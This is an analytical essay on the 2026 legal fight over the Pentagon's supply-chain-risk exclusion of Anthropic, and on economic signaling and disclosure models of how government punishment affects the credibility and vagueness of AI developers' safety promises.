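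Judge Lin reviewed Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's contractor boycott and the designation under the older statute, while the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law. According to the undisputed account in Judge Lin's ruling, Hegseth warned on February 24 that unless Anthropic accepted the term, he would cut it off from other agencies and from companies affiliated with the Pentagon. He therefore tied the broad punishment to the refusal from the start. This counts against reconciling the rulings by supposing that officials excluded Anthropic because of the term and added the other measures because of the publicity.

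The evidence best fits the view that officials were punishing both the contract term and the public statement. Hegseth's threat was explicitly about the term, but Michael's memorandum and the public posts show that the publicity also angered officials and gave them another reason to distrust Anthropic. The best test would have been a developer that gave a final refusal in private and never spoke about it. Anthropic came close when it resisted privately for months, but the Pentagon may have been patient only because it expected the company to give way.

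### A law that requires no bad intent

The two statutes also define a supply chain risk differently. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers only sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, refers to "any person" and adds the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive.

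This reasoning could apply to more than contract terms. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested. Any developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests does something similar. If such training counts as manipulating a product to deny its function, a developer could be excluded because of a safeguard it adopted under a frontier safety framework, even if its contract contained no usage restrictions.

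The secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, as under the older statute, but the majority did not apply that requirement strictly. It let Hegseth choose a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the exclusion a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

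Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat itself. She did not decide whether officials had retaliated against speech, because she would have struck down the exclusion on the statute alone.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and disregarded his own words about the company's "ideology". Anthropic also objects that an American company received less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations do. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes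 the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind weighed against the majority's reading.

The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. If the full court adopted Henderson's approach, Anthropic would win without any decision on whether officials had punished its speech.

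### What a developer would learn from each ruling

Another developer that objects to an "all lawful uses" term must decide whether to refuse it and whether to speak publicly. The two rulings imply different penalties for these choices.

| The developer's choice | If officials punish publicity | If officials punish refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and criticize the demand publicly | Penalty | Penalty |
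| Refuse quietly | No penalty | Penalty |
| Accept, but criticize the demand publicly | Penalty | No penalty |
| Accept and say nothing | No penalty | No penalty |

If Judge Lin was right about the motive, a developer benefits from keeping its restriction without publicizing it, though the public may then never learn of it. If the appeals court was right, secrecy does not help, because the Pentagon knows what its supplier has refused. In that case, the developer can remove the risk only by giving up the restriction, but it can still campaign publicly for AI regulation.

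Whichever court was right, staying silent about a restriction never increases the penalty and may avoid one. A cautious developer that cares about its restriction would therefore probably stop publicizing it first, and drop it only if silence failed to prevent a penalty.

In the September decision, the majority said that speech was not the cause, yet Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. This may be because suppliers have good reason not to annoy officials who can lawfully exclude them without proving bad intent.

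A developer that refuses quietly may be less likely to be punished but also less able to fight the punishment. Judge Lin held that the First Amendment protected what Anthropic told the Pentagon in private as well as what it told the public, but her evidence of motive consisted largely of officials' complaints about the press. A developer that had refused quietly would have had much less evidence to show her. It would also have had more trouble attracting outside supporters like those who defended Anthropic.

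### The evidence of chilled speech

Anthropic's supporters told both courts that the government's measures would silence others. Outsiders filed fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs to inform the judges, according to Anthropic's rehearing petition. One group that filed in both courts was led by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), a free speech organization, and included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online.

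Judge Lin relied on the briefs from the 38 AI workers and the contractors' trade associations to assess the effect on others. Much of the harm the associations described was unrelated to speech. They cited terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and products that members would have to re-engineer because they contained work done with Claude.

These briefs record what people feared in the weeks and months after the designation, but they do not measure behavior. Judge Lin quoted no count of withheld statements and no comparison with an earlier period. The people who filed the briefs also wanted Anthropic to win, and predicting a wide chilling effect helped its case.

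People willing to sign a public brief are also an unusual sample. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed one under their own names, which suggests that the government had not frightened them into silence, but anyone it did frighten would be missing from the court file. The docket of the appeals case lists no brief from OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI as companies. Fear could explain this, but so could reluctance to help a competitor or offend a customer, and companies often leave such briefs to their trade associations.

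Anthropic kept speaking publicly. When the appeals court declined in April to suspend the exclusion, it noted that Anthropic had not shown that its speech had been chilled during the lawsuit, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. But a company that has already been punished and is suing over it has less to lose by speaking, so we can infer little from Anthropic's example about rivals that still have contracts to protect.

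### How much a court victory is worth

A threat deters less if the target expects a judge to stop it. Judge Lin suspended most of the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. The government appealed that order but did not ask for an emergency suspension of it. In August, Judge Lin set aside the designation under the older statute and ruled against the boycott.

The speed of the order mattered a great deal. If the full measures would have cost Anthropic $3 billion between March and December, or about $300 million a month, an order within the first month avoided roughly nine-tenths of the loss. This is a crude estimate, since customers who leave may not return, but it suggests that a developer with good lawyers and some cash could survive the broadest measures.

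By contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while the case went on. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. In the same order, the court acknowledged that Anthropic could not recover its losses even if it won, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

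By early December the exclusion had been in force for nine months. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products fell around the start of September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. A developer may win such a case after its customer has already replaced it. Judge Lin's March order also left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, provided it did so lawfully.

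The procedure also favors the government, because officials who invoke urgency can exclude a supplier first and hear its objections later. Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons on March 19, about two weeks after the exclusion took effect, and the secretary did not reject its request for reconsideration until June 3. The majority held that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless, because Anthropic had by then presented its objections and been turned down.

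Meanwhile, other companies are reacting to the uncertainty. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both rulings could face years of appeals. Contractors have to choose their software long before those appeals would end.

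Litigation has therefore removed part of the threat. For now, a developer can expect a court to block a boycott of its unrelated business, the measure that could have destroyed Anthropic. But a court still can't be expected to protect its Pentagon work, or its place in products that contractors build for the Pentagon, if it refuses a term the department calls essential. Officials who want to exclude the next company have reason to say less about it on social media and to rely on the 2018 law instead of the older statute, since the 2018 law has the looser definition and has so far survived in court.

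## How a threat of punishment changes the value of a promise

A safety promise has drawbacks for a developer even when no official objects to it. Testing delays a release, a missed deadline is embarrassing, and a usage restriction can lose a sale. Developers make promises anyway because they depend on people who can't see how careful they are. An engineer choosing between job offers can't know what a company will decide about dangerous models. A bank can try out a model before buying it, but can't see which problems the developer found and ignored. A regulator deciding whether to leave safety to the industry often has little information beyond the companies' own accounts.

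A public promise reaches all these people at once, but it helps the developer only if they believe it. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when people should believe such statements. Their models suggest that a threat of punishment makes strict safety promises rarer and, under some conditions, more believable.

### Talk that costs nothing

Suppose first that nobody can check or enforce a promise. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) found that a well-informed sender can still convey some information to a receiver who knows that the sender has its own motives. The sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and the receiver learns more when the two sides' interests are closer.

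Suppose developers are spread evenly along a scale of real strictness from 0 to 1, and each wants outsiders to think it 0.1 stricter than it is. If a developer at 0.5 announces 0.6, outsiders who know it wants to exaggerate subtract 0.1, so the developer announces 0.7 instead, and precise numbers soon mean nothing. In the standard version of the model, where the harm from being misjudged grows with the square of the error, developers can still credibly make two broad claims, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". A developer at 0.2 won't make the second claim, because outsiders would then place it at 0.65, far above the 0.3 it wants. If every developer wanted to seem 0.25 stricter than it was, no claim would be informative.

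A threat from the government can sometimes make this kind of talk more credible. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the theory, cites work showing that a statement can gain credibility when two audiences hear it and respond differently. A developer wants engineers to think it strict, but if the Pentagon punishes suppliers that seem strict, the developer also has a reason not to exaggerate. In the example, a threat that cut the temptation to exaggerate from 0.1 to 0.05 would let the developer make three distinguishable claims instead of two. Both audiences must hear the same words, or the developer can exaggerate to engineers and reassure the Pentagon in private. A very large threat would tempt developers to understate their strictness, which also misleads outsiders.

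### Signals that cost something

Costly signals can convey more than talk. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can observe workers' education but not their ability. In its example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and a second, abler group is worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group one half, partly because the second group finds it easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

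A less able worker gains 1 by qualifying, so won't do it if the requirement is more than one unit. Education costs an abler worker half as much, so they will qualify as long as the requirement is below two. Any requirement between one and two units therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in the example. This works only because education costs the abler workers less. Spence noted that if it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

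Some safety promises cost a sincere developer less than an insincere one. A promise to test every model for a month costs little to a developer that would have done so anyway, but it costs other developers a month's sales. Political punishment, however, would cost a sincere developer and an insincere one the same amount if they had the same federal business. By Spence's reasoning, such a penalty can't help show which one is sincere unless the sincere developer also gains more from the promise. For example, its founders may care about the issue of autonomous weapons itself, or its best staff may leave if it gives in to political pressure.

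The timing of a loss also matters. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a country's leaders can make a commitment believable. They can tie their hands, so that they will suffer later if they back down, for instance from their own voters' anger. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilizing troops. A developer ties its hands when it publishes a safety framework that staff and journalists can hold it to, and sinks costs when it pays for a testing laboratory.

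CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It classed public commitments to test models as tying hands and listed two further kinds of signal. Installment costs are incurred over time, as with continuing verification of AI systems. Reducible costs are incurred at the start but can be recovered later, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret. CSET also studied how private developers release language models. As an example of an installment cost, it gave Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released something similarly capable.

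CSET was writing about signals whose senders are penalized for backing down. In 2026 the Pentagon instead penalized a refusal to back down. If Anthropic gave up its red lines, its critics would embarrass it, but the Pentagon would also stop punishing it. The threat therefore makes a promise harder to keep, but keeping it reveals more about the developer. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating these two functions, commitment and signaling, which earlier scholars had often confused. A promise under threat may be better evidence of what a developer wants today, but it may also be less reliable as a guarantee of what the developer will do next year.

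A public stand can be a bluff even when it is expensive. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilizing an army both costs money and improves the chance of winning a war. In his model, this sometimes lets leaders bluff when they don't mean to fight, which they could not do if mobilizing only cost money or only made it harder to back down. A public refusal to the Pentagon similarly puts sales at risk but also attracts supporters who make the fight easier to win.

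### A penalty on every promise

Unlike cheap-talk models, another group of models assumes that a company can stay silent but can't lie. If disclosure is also free, companies end up disclosing. Smith illustrates this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that the rest average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 gains by revealing theirs. The remaining students then average 2.45, and the process continues until nobody gains by staying silent.

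Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) studied what happens when disclosure has a cost. To apply their result to safety promises, suppose again that developers' strictness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that outsiders reward each developer according to how strict they think it is. A developer with strictness x that makes a truthful promise receives x minus a cost c, which includes the expected punishment. A silent developer receives the average strictness of all silent developers.

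If everyone below some threshold T stays silent, that average is T/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c.

Developers below 2c stay silent, and the rest promise.

| Cost of promising (c) | Share that stays silent | Average strictness of silent developers | Average strictness of those that promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
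| 0.3 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | None promise |

As the penalty for making a promise rises, outsiders learn less from a developer's silence. At a penalty of 0.1, they know that a silent developer is among the least strict fifth. At 0.3, they know only that it is among the least strict three-fifths, and at 0.5 it could have any level of strictness.

A government that punishes all safety promises helps the least careful developers by making them look more careful than they are. Without punishment, outsiders would know that a developer at 0.05 was at 0.05. When promising brings a penalty of 0.3, they place that developer at 0.3, along with every other company that stays silent. A developer at 0.9 keeps its full reputation by promising, but it loses 0.3 to the penalty.

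The industry would also prefer silence in this model. Outsiders' estimates always average 0.5, so one developer gains reputation only if others lose it, and whatever developers spend on promising is a loss to the group. Smith notes that firms would therefore like to commit in advance never to disclose. Jovanovic went further and concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society. That conclusion applies poorly to AI safety, where the public can use what it learns to decide which models to trust and what to regulate. Based on the model, though, developers might welcome an excuse for all of them to say less.

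Even without any penalty, a young company may be silent because it has not yet worked out a safety policy, and it cannot prove that it has none. If half of all developers had no policy and the model were otherwise the same, developers with a policy would stay silent whenever its strictness was below about 0.41, because outsiders could not tell them apart from those without one. A new company's silence is therefore weaker evidence of fear than the silence of a company that used to publish.

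### A penalty on strict promises only

In one week of June 2026, the US government penalized one kind of safety commitment and asked AI developers for more of another. On June 2, an executive order called on developers to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before release. On June 5, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some policy experts saw the directive as a response to the government's dispute with Anthropic.

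A second version of the model captures this better. In it, a promise stricter than 0.5 brings a penalty K, weaker promises bring none, and developers may promise less than they practise. For example, a company that tests for eight weeks can truthfully promise "at least four". Verrecchia describes similar "at least" claims in earnings forecasts, where a manager is truthful but leaves investors unsure of the exact figure.

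Developers up to 0.5 have no penalty to avoid, so silence collapses among them as it did among the students, and each promises exactly what it practises. A stricter developer has a choice. It can promise everything it does and receive x − K, or it can promise only 0.5 and receive the average strictness of all the developers that do the same. If those between 0.5 and T take the second course, their average is (0.5 + T)/2. At the threshold the two options are equal:

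T − K = (0.5 + T)/2, and therefore T = 0.5 + 2K.

With a penalty of 0.1, the threshold is 0.7. Developers with a strictness between 0.5 and 0.7 promise only 0.5, and outsiders estimate their strictness at 0.6. The share of developers making strict promises falls from 50 percent to 30 percent, and the average strictness of those that still do rises from 0.75 to 0.85. With a penalty of 0.2, only 10 percent make strict promises, with an average strictness of 0.95, and at 0.25 none do.

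Every developer in this calculation is still as careful as before. A developer at 0.65, for example, does the same amount of testing but no longer promises to do it. Outsiders would see promises cluster just below the level that officials punish. Smith describes a related model by Wagenhofer, in which a company faces an opponent who is more likely to harm it after good news. In some outcomes of that model, the company discloses only moderately good results.

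The opposite kind of threat can also produce clustering, so clustering alone does not prove fear. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) shows that companies disclose more when a government threatens stricter disclosure rules, and that most disclose just enough to prevent those rules. An American developer may face both pressures at once, with the Pentagon pushing it to weaken its promises to one threshold and legislators pushing it to strengthen them to another. To tell which pressure caused the clustering, we would need to know whether the promises were stricter or weaker before they clustered.

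### How much more believable

An outsider who knows only that a developer's promise is above 0.5 should expect a strictness of 0.75 if there is no penalty and 0.85 if the penalty is 0.1. In this sense, punishment makes strict promises more believable. But the average rises only because the less strict developers have stopped making such promises, and outsiders can no longer tell a developer at 0.5 from one at 0.7.

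The same sorting can separate sincere developers from insincere ones when nobody can check the promise. Imagine ten developers that all publish the same red line. Five mean it and five don't, so an outsider who trusts any one of them has a 50 percent chance of being right. Officials then threaten to punish the developers for it, and four insincere developers and two sincere ones give up the red line. Three of the four that keep it are sincere, so the chance rises to 75 percent. The public has better grounds for believing the red lines that remain, but only three sincere developers still have one, down from five.

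All of this depends on Spence's condition, which here means that the threat must drive away more insincere developers than sincere ones. If three of each had given up, half of the remaining four would still be insincere and outsiders would have learned nothing.

Anthropic's refusal in February looks like good evidence of sincerity by this test. If the company had seen its two red lines as marketing, it would probably have given them up once Hegseth threatened its business with other agencies and military contractors. The boycott it risked matters here, not the small losses that followed.

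But the dispute also brought Anthropic customers and improved its standing among engineers. If its leaders foresaw those benefits, a purely commercial company might have refused too. I find it hard to believe such a company would have risked its computing supply for good publicity.

 

The evidence also covers only the promises under threat, not the safety framework that Anthropic loosened the same week. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon does not refute that criticism, because a developer can be sincere about autonomous weapons and still rewrite its testing commitments when competitors catch up.

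### Where the assumptions fail

Both calculations assume that outsiders can check promises, or at least that developers can't promise more than they practise. Jovanovic warned that his own results seemed to depend on this assumption. Auditors and the risk of lawsuits make it reasonable in finance, but it often fails in AI. Anthropic itself could not see directly what the Pentagon did with Claude, so no outsider could have confirmed that the military respected the red lines.

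Testing is only somewhat easier to check. Developers describe it in system cards, which are technical reports on how they built and evaluated a model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, and did not evaluate the models directly. Outsiders working from such documents can find gaps in a developer's account, but they can't easily find a test that the developer ran badly.

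Most AI promises therefore fall between talk that has no consequences and disclosure that can't be false. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this middle ground, where a sender can misreport but faces consequences for doing so. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easy it is to send a signal without doing what it implies. Turning down a contract is hard to fake, while a promise to "strive" for something is easy. A penalty won't make such a promise much more informative if the developer can satisfy officials and the public with the same words.

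The second calculation also assumes that a developer can stay strict while promising less. This is plausible for testing, since a company can run more tests than it announces, but mostly false for usage restrictions. A developer that signs an "all lawful uses" term could still train the model to refuse certain tasks or negotiate a private limit. If it does neither, signing removes the protection itself as well as the public's knowledge of it.

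The penalty also varies between developers. A developer with no government business and few suppliers that depend on the Pentagon loses little by keeping a red line. If the most careful developers are also the most exposed, punishment could make them the first to stop making promises, leaving promises mainly from companies with little to lose. The remaining promises might then be less strict on average. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to a promise from a company that had a lot to lose.

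Verrecchia cautions that results in this field are highly sensitive to how researchers set up their models. Only a dozen developers have safety frameworks, so a fall from 50 to 30 percent would mean about two companies changing their minds, which could easily happen for unrelated reasons. The calculations are more useful for showing the direction of the effect than its size.

### Punishing one company to warn the rest

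The models above assume that the penalty will be imposed, but punishing Anthropic also hurt the Pentagon, which lost an AI model its own staff valued. One explanation is that officials wanted to influence the next developer they dealt with. Judge Lin found that they meant to make a public example of Anthropic, and an official reportedly spoke of setting the tone for talks with Anthropic's competitors.

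Economists studied the same problem with chain stores. A chain has shops in many towns, and in each town a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can respond by sharing the market or by starting a price war that hurts both. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that fighting the first few rivals would not deter the rest if everyone knows that fighting loses money. The chain has no reason to fight in the last town, since no rivals are left to deter. The last rival knows this and opens a shop whatever happened before, so the chain has no reason to fight in the second-to-last town either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

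Kreps and Wilson (1982) found in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that the chain's threat becomes credible again if rivals think there is a small chance that it enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early, because fighting keeps that suspicion alive, while a single concession proves that it does not enjoy them.

In their model, a rival gains b if the chain shares the market and loses 1 − b if it fights. With n towns left, the rival stays out if it thinks the chance that the chain likes fighting exceeds bⁿ. If b is one half and rivals initially put that chance at 10 percent, they stay out until only three towns remain. A chain with 20 towns therefore deters the first 17 rivals without a fight. An initial suspicion of 1 percent is enough to deter the first 14.

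*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reached a similar result in a model where fighting always loses money in the short run. The chain's rivals merely suspect that it may follow a fixed rule, such as always fighting. As that suspicion shrinks toward zero, so does the probability that a price war ever happens, but the threat can still deter rivals. If the Pentagon never punishes a second AI developer, the reason may be that the threat deterred other developers from testing it.

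The comparison with the Pentagon is fairly close. A developer that insists on a usage restriction is like someone opening a rival shop, and excluding that developer is like starting a price war. Hegseth's January memorandum and the posts of February 27 gave developers reason to suspect that some officials would enjoy the fight. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation for toughness is worth more when its owner can use it often and for a long time. The Pentagon buys AI repeatedly, so it had a lot to gain from making an example of a developer early. That gain should shrink as the administration nears the end of its term in January 2029, unless developers expect its successor to behave the same way.

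But unlike a chain store, the US government does not make decisions as a single body. In the model of Kreps and Wilson, one concession destroys a reputation for toughness. Officials contradicted one another about Anthropic in 2026, so other developers could not tell whether the government had conceded. A court had also stopped the harshest measures, and the chain-store models do not include courts. Both facts should have made Anthropic's example less frightening than the models imply.

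Kreps and Wilson also considered a rival with its own reputation to protect because it will face the same chain many times. Each side then keeps fighting, hoping the other will give in first, even if both are almost certain to lose money. Anthropic was in something like this position. It sells to many customers and governments, and if it had given up its last two restrictions in February, all of them would have learned that enough pressure could remove any restriction it set. A smaller developer with no such reputation would have less reason to fight and could accept the Pentagon's terms.

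## Why a company might turn to vague or private promises

A developer can't show different versions of a public safety promise to different readers. An engineer may see the promise as a reason to join the company, while a Pentagon official may see it as a sign that the company will be a difficult supplier.

Nolan reported that Anthropic's share prospectus said the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also warned of political backlash, but Stanciuc noted that this warning did not name Trump or his administration. Mowshowitz thought the company wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

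### When a second audience makes talk more honest

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out when listeners should believe a speaker in this position. In their model, the speaker knows which of two things is true, and two listeners do not. The speaker can offer them only cheap talk, meaning statements that are neither binding nor verifiable. Each listener then acts on what she believes, and both actions affect the speaker.

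Suppose an AI developer is either strict or flexible about military use, and neither engineers nor officials can tell which. A strict developer gains 3 if engineers believe it is strict. A flexible developer gains only 1 from the same belief, because engineers who join for its principles will leave when they learn that it is flexible. Officials impose a penalty P on any developer they believe is strict.

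In private, both types of developer will tell engineers they are strict and tell officials they are flexible, so neither audience learns anything. In public, both audiences hear the same statement. A strict developer that says it is strict gets 3 − P, a flexible one that falsely says so gets 1 − P, and either type gets 0 by saying it is flexible. Strict developers therefore tell the truth if P is below 3, and flexible ones do if P is above 1. When P is between 1 and 3, both audiences can believe what developers say in public.

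Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. In one of their examples, a firm wants a high credit rating and low wage demands. In private, it would be tempted to claim high profits to the rating agency and low profits to the union, so neither would believe it. When both hear the same claim, the firm has less reason to lie, because overstating profits would encourage higher wage demands and understating them would hurt its credit rating.

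A moderate threat can thus make public promises more honest, but a severe one can make them worthless, because once P exceeds 3, strict developers also say they are flexible and outsiders can no longer tell the two types apart. The useful range of P exists only because strict developers gain more than flexible ones from being trusted, a condition that costly signals also require. If both types gained 3, the range would shrink to a single point.

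Speaking publicly can also make a developer less honest than it would be in private. Suppose a developer is describing its safeguards to an outside testing laboratory, and either type gains 1 if the laboratory understands it correctly, because the tests will be more useful. In private, both types tell the truth. If officials are also listening and penalize strictness by 2, a strict developer does better by hiding its strictness. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and give the example of a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the subject will read it.

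In their model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener privately would also be honest with both in public. That rule depends on having only two types of speaker. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third type and found cases where private statements convey information but no public statement is credible. Real developers vary widely in how strict they are, so the rule may not hold for them.

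*Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) reaches a conclusion more favorable to public speech. In its model, a chairperson needs a group's votes to launch a project. Private messages give the chairperson no advantage, because each member knows the chairperson will say whatever is most likely to win that member's vote. Public messages work better when two members each share some interests with the chairperson but conflict with each other, because publicly taking one side earns that side's trust. But engineers and officials don't vote together on a single project, so the 1989 model fits a developer's situation better.

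The effect also appears when people play these games in a laboratory. Battaglini and Makarov found clear evidence in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* that adding a second audience changed communication between the sender and the first. Senders also conveyed more information in the games where honest talk is possible in theory.

### Why a developer might prefer to be misunderstood

A developer that could make a believable public statement may still prefer not to. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted. Each will stay if she thinks she has an even chance, but will leave if she learns that the other has been chosen. To keep both, the boss reveals nothing.

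A developer can be in the same position. Suppose engineers will work for it only if they see at least a 40 percent chance that it is strict, and officials will buy from it only if they see at least a 40 percent chance that it is flexible. If both groups think strict and flexible are equally likely, the developer keeps both. Any clear, credible statement will lose it one of them. Silence would also work in this example, but when most rivals have published something, outsiders tend to assume the worst about a company that has not. A vague statement avoids that suspicion while revealing little to either group.

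Vagueness stops working when officials ask a developer to sign a contract. A developer can keep a blog post ambiguous, but if the Pentagon demands an "all lawful uses" term, the developer has to accept it, refuse it or negotiate different wording.

*Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) models deliberate vagueness by assuming that readers may interpret the same words differently. In Crawford and Sobel's older model, a claim such as "above 0.3" is imprecise, but everyone knows what it means. In Blume and Board's model, the sender chooses a message between 0 and 1, and the receiver hears that number plus a random error. The truth is either 0 or 1, and the sender always wants the receiver's estimate to be higher than the truth.

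A sender whose true value is 1 says 1. A sender whose true value is 0 could identify itself as clearly as the language allows by saying 0, but it often chooses a number in between. In one example, it says 0.26 when the receiver starts out 75 percent sure that the truth is 1, the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be half a point too high, and the typical error is also half a point. This corresponds to a lax developer using some of a strict developer's wording without copying the whole promise.

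Blume and Board found that, in their model's stable outcomes, senders become vaguer as their interests diverge from the receiver's. But a political threat does not always increase that divergence. A developer that used to exaggerate its strictness has less reason to do so once officials punish strictness, so a mild threat might make its wording clearer. A strong threat could make the same developer want to seem laxer than it is, which would make its wording vaguer again. This is a guess, since their model has only one audience.

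Vague language can also help communication in the model. A sender limited to two exact statements may prefer to lie. If its message could be partly misunderstood, the sender may instead reveal some information to the receiver.

Vagueness works better on some readers than on others. In an experiment by Deversi and co-authors, senders profited from vague statements by fooling receivers who didn't think about why a statement was vague. Requiring precision made messages easier to interpret, but fewer types of sender disclosed anything. The naive receivers were still better off overall. A specialist who compares safety policies should be harder to fool than a customer who skims one, so a vague promise may still work on the general public after experts have dismissed it.

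A company may also write vaguely because its own staff disagree. *Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023) reviews research that began with the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg in the 1980s. Eisenberg argued that ambiguity lets people with different views agree on something abstract, which he called "unified diversity". It also lets an organization change its goals while its members feel that little has changed. And it protects the organization's position by letting it deny an interpretation that turns out to be embarrassing.

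An AI developer might make its policy vague so that people who disagree can all sign it, even if no one there is afraid of the government. A safety team and a sales team could both sign "We deploy our models responsibly" even if they disagreed about every release. In one merger that Cappellaro and colleagues describe, early drafts of an agreement gave more detail about which services each site would have, but the participants removed it so that everyone could sign comfortably.

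### What a vague safety promise looks like

The clauses below are invented, but each pair shows a common way to weaken a promise while keeping its subject.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold becomes a judgement | "We will not release a model that scores above 60 percent on our bioweapons test." | "We will not release a model that we judge to pose unacceptable biological risk." |
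| "Will" becomes "aim to" | "We will publish test results seven days before each release." | "We aim to publish test results in a timely manner." |
| A ban becomes compliance with existing law | "Customers may not use our models to fire weapons without human approval." | "Customers must follow all laws that apply to their use of our models." |
| A named body becomes an unnamed one | "The board's safety committee must approve each release." | "Appropriate internal bodies must approve each release." |
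| A fixed standard becomes a relative one | "We will delay a release until its safeguards pass our tests." | "We will delay a release until its safeguards pass our tests, unless a rival offers a similar model." |

Under the first clause, a developer that releases a model scoring 61 percent has broken its promise. Under the revised clause, it has done so only if it had itself judged the model too dangerous, and outsiders would need internal documents to prove that. Similarly, a developer that promises only to "aim" to publish on time can miss every date without breaking its promise.

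Unlike the others, the third change introduces a clear clause, but the clause adds almost nothing because customers already have to obey the law. If the law permits a weapon to fire without human approval, the developer no longer forbids it. This is the only change in the table that gives a military customer something it wants. If developers were mainly responding to the Pentagon, we would therefore expect them to replace bans with references to the law more often than they make their testing schedules vaguer.

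Developers were already making vague promises before the Pentagon's ultimatum. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions like pausing development. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments, five months before Hegseth's memorandum on "any lawful use" language.

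Safety laws can encourage vagueness too. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Such a law gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer wording like "aim to", even if the company faces no risk of political retaliation.

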